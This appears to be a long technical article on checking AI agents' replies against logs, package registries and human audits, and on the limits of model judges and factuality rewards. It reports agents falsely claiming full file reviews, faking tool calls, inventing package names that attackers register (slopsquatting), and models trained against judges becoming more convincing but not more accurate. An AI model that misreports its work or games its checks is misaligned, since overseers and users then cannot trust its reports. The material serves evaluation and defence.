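| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |

The agent scored lower with access to the records than without it on two of the three groups. It may have used its tools badly, or the questions may have been partly guessable from their wording. One model and 96 questions are also too few to support Flynt's suggestion that plausible answers based on bad evidence are common.

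In the firmware example, GroundEval could confirm that the assistant had opened the file and the manual. It would catch the wrong offset only if the contract contained the right one.

### Comparing claimed work with the log

An agent's statements about its own work, such as "I reviewed all the files", can also be checked from the log alone. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and ran each task 20 times. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

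A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool output, which is a lenient standard. Claude Opus 4.8 then received the agent's reply and the list of unread files, and decided whether the reply claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or didn't mention it. Because the program had already determined which files were unread, the judge only had to interpret the reply's wording.

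| Model | Read something from every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 0% | 25% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 31% | 8% | 21% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 35% | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 39% | 1% | 13% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 8% | 54% | 20% | 76% |
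| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 42% | 5% | 10% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 48% | 14% | 13% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 42% | 15% | 10% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 28% | 46% | 8% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 34% | 22% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 44% | 31% | 3% | 96% |
| All models | 32% | 36% | 19% | 13% | 80% |

The last column counts both false claims and unmentioned gaps. Each model has 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks and has 40.

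The false claims often hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

In another experiment with six of the models, agents read more files when they were required to split the work among subagents. But when a review was still incomplete, the reply was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

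These rates are far higher than the 4.6% rate of dishonest coding summaries that Digital Applied reported for Fable 5, but the two tests measure different things. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The rates describe long file reviews and shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general.

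These checks depend on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence that agents had faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log itself, and signed receipts like Basu's would make later changes detectable.

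### Invented software packages

Software packages are the clearest case for looking up values in an outside registry. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name, usually from PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Both registries are public, so a program can check whether a name exists in a fraction of a second.

A judge working from memory may not know whether a software package named in a reply exists. *LLM as a Judge* (Burton, Shala and Das) describes a test at the security company Trend Micro in which a model recommended installing a Python package called `mlj`. MLJ is a real machine-learning tool, but for the language Julia. GPT-4, acting as the judge, missed the error. The team then used a model to extract the package names from each reply and a program to look them up, which exposed the invented ones.

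*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of made-up package names, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models generated 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

The latest rates come from Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, which reused the same prompts on five newer models. Churilov revised the results in November 2026 after checking every name against the live registries:

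| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Replies with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected replies partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The lowest rate is almost the same as the lowest in the earlier study, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. The one open model now does about as well as the commercial ones. The two studies extracted package names in different ways, so this comparison is approximate. None of the five models could search, and all have successors, so a current agent that looks packages up may do much better.

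### Why attackers register invented names

Anyone can publish a package under an unused name, and neither registry reviews a new publisher's first upload. Attackers can exploit this through what security researchers call slopsquatting. They ask models many coding questions, collect the made-up package names in the replies, and publish malicious code under those names. A programmer who later gets the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code.

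The attack works only if models repeat the package names they invent, and they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each another ten times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

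Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, only 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware. Others may be harmless, since researchers sometimes reserve a name to keep attackers from using it.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a package name, `react-codeshift`, that a model had apparently invented by blending the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name appeared in instruction files for AI agents, which people copied until 237 code repositories contained it. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026. The package then received one to four downloads on most days, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

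If an agent read one of those files and repeated the name in its reply, the reply would pass a search of the log, because the name occurred in a tool output. Only a check of the registry could show that the package didn't exist. After 14 January, that check would have found a package with that name.

### Why existence is not enough

Registry lookups produce false alarms when the program extracts the wrong name. Python code that uses the image library Pillow contains the line `import PIL`, so a program that looks up PIL is checking the wrong package. Churilov's earlier results included many such errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a recheck cut the number of package mentions counted as invented from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names and 51 were packages that already existed but were missing from an outdated list.

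Churilov queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, to avoid treating a temporary failure as proof of absence. The program counted a name as absent only if all the queries agreed, and otherwise marked it as unknown.

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a name that exists may belong to the wrong package or a malicious one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) checked package names suggested by coding models that run on a user's own computer, using a lookup followed by a classifier trained on package names and their registry details. Half of the names they flagged as hallucinations, including `pil`, were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup alone would have passed them.

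At least 23 of the package names that Churilov's models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. A useful check therefore covers who published a package, when they published it, and whether it does what the reply describes. The publisher and date are in the registry, but a model or a person has to judge whether the package suits the task.

Record numbers have the same weakness. If a company has used 4,000 of the 10,000 possible CFG numbers, an invented one has a 40% chance of matching a real record. Finding CFG-2207 in the database would therefore not be enough to confirm the firmware reply. Someone would still have to open the record and check whether it defines the serial number's layout.

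## Combining procedure and fact checks in one review

Reading a record takes longer than checking that it exists, whether a model or a person does the reading. A review can therefore start with the quickest check and use the slower ones for whatever that check doesn't settle.

### The order of the checks

1. A program looks for every typed value in the log and, if there is one, in an outside registry. This costs almost nothing, so it can cover every reply.
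2. A language model takes the claims that the program couldn't settle and compares each one with the relevant part of the log.
3. A procedure judge reads the trajectory and grades the steps.
4. A person reads a random sample of the replies that passed and traces each value to its source. By the earlier estimate, this takes about 15 minutes and costs $7.75 for a reply with six claims.

The first two checks produce a verdict on facts and the third a verdict on procedure. The fourth measures how much the others miss. The firmware reply would get these results:

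| Check | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Program matching | 0x1F40 differs from the search result, 0x1F04; CFG-2207 has no source; the length and section number match | Facts: fail |
| Claim checking | The manual confirms the configuration block and the plain text | Facts: still fail |
| Procedure judge | All five steps are sound | Procedure: pass |

Engineers can see from the two verdicts that the research was sound and that the errors arose while the model was writing. A single "fail" might lead them to replace a search tool that works.

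The second check depends on giving the model the right evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found on seven benchmarks that what judges saw mattered more than which of three judges they used, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. About a tenth of the source material provided almost all of the benefit, so a few relevant lines of the log may often be enough.

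Missing evidence does further damage if the review sends a blocked reply back for correction. One system's answers got worse when it revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to be consistent with.

### Averaging and blocking

If the two verdicts are averaged, a high procedure score can offset false claims. The firmware reply scores 5/5 for procedure and 4/6 for facts, so its average is 83%, and a gate with an 80% threshold releases it. At that threshold, a reply with perfect procedure needs only 60% for facts, so two of every five claims could be false.

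A judge that gives one overall score can make the same mistake without any explicit averaging. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code review in which the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a person gave 2. Judges tended to give too much credit for clear names and tidy structure, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs.

A better rule is to block any reply that contains a contradicted consequential claim, whatever its other scores. A claim is consequential if a user could come to harm by acting on it. The team can list the relevant types in advance, such as offsets, prices, doses and dates, so the judge doesn't have to weigh each case. Under this rule, the contradicted offset blocks the firmware reply. CFG-2207 has no source but nothing contradicts it, so the assistant could be told to find a source or remove it.

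Claims about the assistant's own actions need stricter treatment. If the assistant claims to have cancelled a subscription but the log shows no cancellation, the reviewer should treat the claim as contradicted, because a complete log would have recorded one.

Applying the rule only to important claims also reduces false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and only three of a reply's 20 claims can block it, the chance of a false alarm would fall from the earlier 64% to 14%.

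The procedure verdict needs its own blocking rule, for cases such as a correct refund without an eligibility check.

### How many flags are real

Even an accurate review raises many false alarms when most replies are sound. Suppose 5% of replies contain an error, and the review catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the sound replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag 40 of the 50 with an error and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 without one, so only about 46% of its flags would be correct.

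| Replies with an error | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real flags per 1,000 replies | False flags per 1,000 replies | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

Perfect recall would barely improve the share, while cutting false alarms to 1% would raise it to 81%. The share also falls as the assistant improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

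A review like the one in the first row is still useful. It reduces the error rate among released replies from 5% to 1.1%. If a person reads only the flagged replies, finding each real error costs about $17, compared with $155 when reading replies at random.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges were right to flag steps in customer-service and data-analysis runs. Annotators examined 1,131 flagged steps and decided that 287 (25%) should not have been flagged. For another 289, the judge had found the right step but explained the error badly. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised false flags 41% of the time with little reasoning and 16% of the time with more.

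Checking the flags took 20 to 30 minutes per run. The annotators read only runs with at least one flag and did not search for errors that the judges had missed, so the study can't measure recall.

### Estimating the true error rate

The share of replies that a review flags is not the share with errors. It includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. Specificity is the share of error-free replies that the review passes, or one minus the false-alarm rate. The flagged rate is then

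flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a review flags 4% of replies, with a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99, the estimated true error rate is 0.03/0.19, or about 16%, which is four times the flagged rate. As a check, 158 of 1,000 replies would contain errors at that rate. The review would flag 32 of them and 8 of the 842 sound replies, for a total of 40, or 4%.

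The estimate is very sensitive to specificity when few replies have flags:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate, with 4% flagged and recall of 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 16% |
| 0.98 | 11% |
| 0.97 | 6% |
| 0.96 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.96, false alarms alone could account for all the flags. Below that, the formula gives a negative corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which estimated specificity from 94 labelled cases, sets such results to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three suitable labels for one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

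The denominator is recall minus the false-alarm rate, the same difference that paired discrimination measures on matched runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. A judge that barely distinguishes sound replies from false ones therefore can't provide a reliable error rate, however many replies it grades.

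The correction fails when the gate flags nothing. With a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99, a flagged rate of zero gives −0.01/0.19, or an error rate of about −5%. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the coffee-ordering agent, whose gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Because the gate was disconnected from the judge's scores, its recall for those defects was zero and its specificity was 1, so the formula gives 0/0. No correction can recover an error rate from a gate that never flags anything, so a person has to read some of the conversations.

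### What a clean audit can establish

Suppose a person reads 100 randomly chosen replies that passed the review and finds no errors. The error rate among all passed replies, p, may still be above zero. The chance of drawing 100 sound replies is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The person can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of passed replies contain an error.

The rule of three generalises this result to an upper limit of about 3/n after n clean cases. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean replies, or 75 hours of reading at a cost of $2,325. If the reader finds one error among 100 replies, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%.

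A clean audit of 100 passed replies is weak evidence of high recall. In the earlier example, the review passes about 912 of 1,000 replies, and 10 of those contain an error. An audit of 100 of them would find no errors about a third of the time. A clean audit is also consistent with an error rate just under 3%, which would mean about 27 missed errors. Since the review caught 40, its recall could be as low as 60%.

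The limit also holds only if the reader finds every error. Two annotators in the coffee-agent study independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If a reader catches 60% of false replies, finding none in 100 replies rules out only error rates above about 5%.

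### Building a test set of planted errors

A team can measure which kinds of errors the review misses by planting errors of known types in replies. An audit of passed replies finds too few errors to show this.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for such tests. It generates pairs of conversations about the same document and puts one flaw in one turn of one conversation. A judge must pick the better conversation, identify the flawed turn and choose the type of flaw from seven options. The judge gets credit only if all three answers are right. With five turns, random guessing would succeed about once in 70 attempts, compared with once in two if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

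A fact reviewer can meet the same standard. If the planted error is the offset 0x1F40 and the reviewer fails the reply because it doubts section 4.2, it has reached the right verdict without finding the error. A test set for agents' replies could work as follows:

1. Collect real runs and have a person trace every value in the replies, correcting any errors.
2. Copy each reply and plant one error in the copy. Record the altered claim, the true value and the error type.
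3. Have a person confirm that the planted statement is false and that the rest of the reply is unchanged and still consistent with it.
4. Give the reviewer each reply separately, with its log, in random order. Count a catch only if the reviewer fails the altered reply, identifies the altered claim and names the right error type.
5. Use its flags on the clean replies to measure the false-alarm rate.

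Useful types of error include a miscopied value, a real value attached to the wrong thing, an invented identifier, a finding reported from an empty result, and a real source cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Each type needs varied wording, because the support-desk judge caught every invented voucher but almost none of the other promises.

Tang and colleagues used automated checks to confirm that each flaw was in the intended turn and that the source supported every other claim. These checks removed 379 of 1,200 pairs. The researchers then dropped 118 pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, 17 that people had found faulty or ambiguous, and the hardest 5% of the rest, leaving 652.

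They removed the hardest pairs because labelling mistakes were most common there. That makes sense for ranking judges, but it would distort a measurement of recall. The team needs to know about errors that every judge misses, so a person should check such cases before anyone discards them.

The model that writes the errors also affects how judges rank. GPT-5.5 generated the main set of pairs and ranked second among 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. A team should therefore plant errors with a program or with a model other than the one it is testing.

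Judges caught invented answers more easily than most other flaws, probably because they could check the answers against the document. RankJudge has no separate category for plain factual errors, so this result may not apply to errors such as swapped digits.

The test set also has to be large enough. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 71% to 87%. Even if it raises no false alarms on 100 clean replies, its specificity could still be as low as 97%, which would lower the estimated error rate in the Rogan-Gladen example from 20% to 6%.

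### When judge scores train the model

Developers also use judge scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a request, a judge or program scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An error that the judge can't detect doesn't lower a reply's score. If two firmware replies differ only in the offset and the judge gives them the same score, training doesn't favor the one with the correct offset.

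Training can even encourage such errors. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for a reassuring sentence and deducts 1 point if it detects that the sentence is false. The support-desk judge detected 18% of invented promises. At that rate, an invented promise would gain 0.02 points on average, so the model would learn to write more of them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training on a judge with no reference answer raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

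A reward based only on procedure could have a similar effect. The closest test, in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), trained a small model on school mathematics with different rewards. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, 97% of answers had the right format, but accuracy improved only a third as much as it did with a reward for correct answers. When 10% of the answer-checker's verdicts were reversed, the model still kept 91% of the accuracy gain in one run and all of it in another. Occasional mistakes in a reward therefore seem less damaging than a reward that measures the wrong thing.

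### Rewards for factuality

Rewarding true claims directly can reduce errors, but it can also make replies less useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta with the reward

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the reply and F is the number that web evidence supports. W is 1 if a judge prefers the reply to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the researchers varied the weights λ and μ:

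| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per reply | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least helpful replies, because the model had learned to add true statements that did not answer the question. In an early experiment, a reply to a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term solved most of this problem, according to comparisons made by GPT-4o and not checked by people.

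Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used an all-or-nothing reward that resembles the blocking rule. A reply earned 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-8B, this reward reduced the share of false claims in long replies from 61.9% to 37.5% and barely changed the model's score on a test of general helpfulness, which went from 54.7 to 53.9. A reward based on the percentage of supported claims reduced the share of false claims to 40.6% but lowered the helpfulness score to 42.2. Training with a general quality judge raised the share of false claims to 65.4%.

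On biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false statements. This result depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the researchers weakened it, the model learned to write short, uninformative replies. The reward also penalized only claims that a document contradicted, so an invented record like CFG-2207 could have gone unpunished.

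A stricter reward caused a clearer loss of content. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave credit only to replies with no unsupported or contradicted sentences. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported replies rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the replies' coverage of the information the question called for fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. When the reward also included coverage and relevance, coverage rose to 49.9% and 27.3% of replies were fully supported, still more than with the original model.

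In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), penalising false claims throughout training also reduced them, apparently because the model's descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. A firmware assistant trained this way might say only that the serial number is in the configuration block, which is true but doesn't tell the technician where to read.

The published gains may also be hard to repeat. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-created five training methods, including the one from Meta, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, they found almost no improvement over the untrained version. One apparent gain came from a model that answered in about one sentence. The researchers used only about a tenth of the Meta method's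 original training, so the comparison does not test that method at full strength.

They also found that the claim checker was less reliable when it rejected claims than when it accepted them. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where their labels agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward based on such a checker penalizes many true statements, especially those with hard-to-find evidence, and a model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out.

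Training a model against a checker makes that checker's scores weaker evidence of accuracy, because the model may have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. A team that trains on its fact checks should therefore keep some out of training and use those, along with human audits, to decide whether to release the model.
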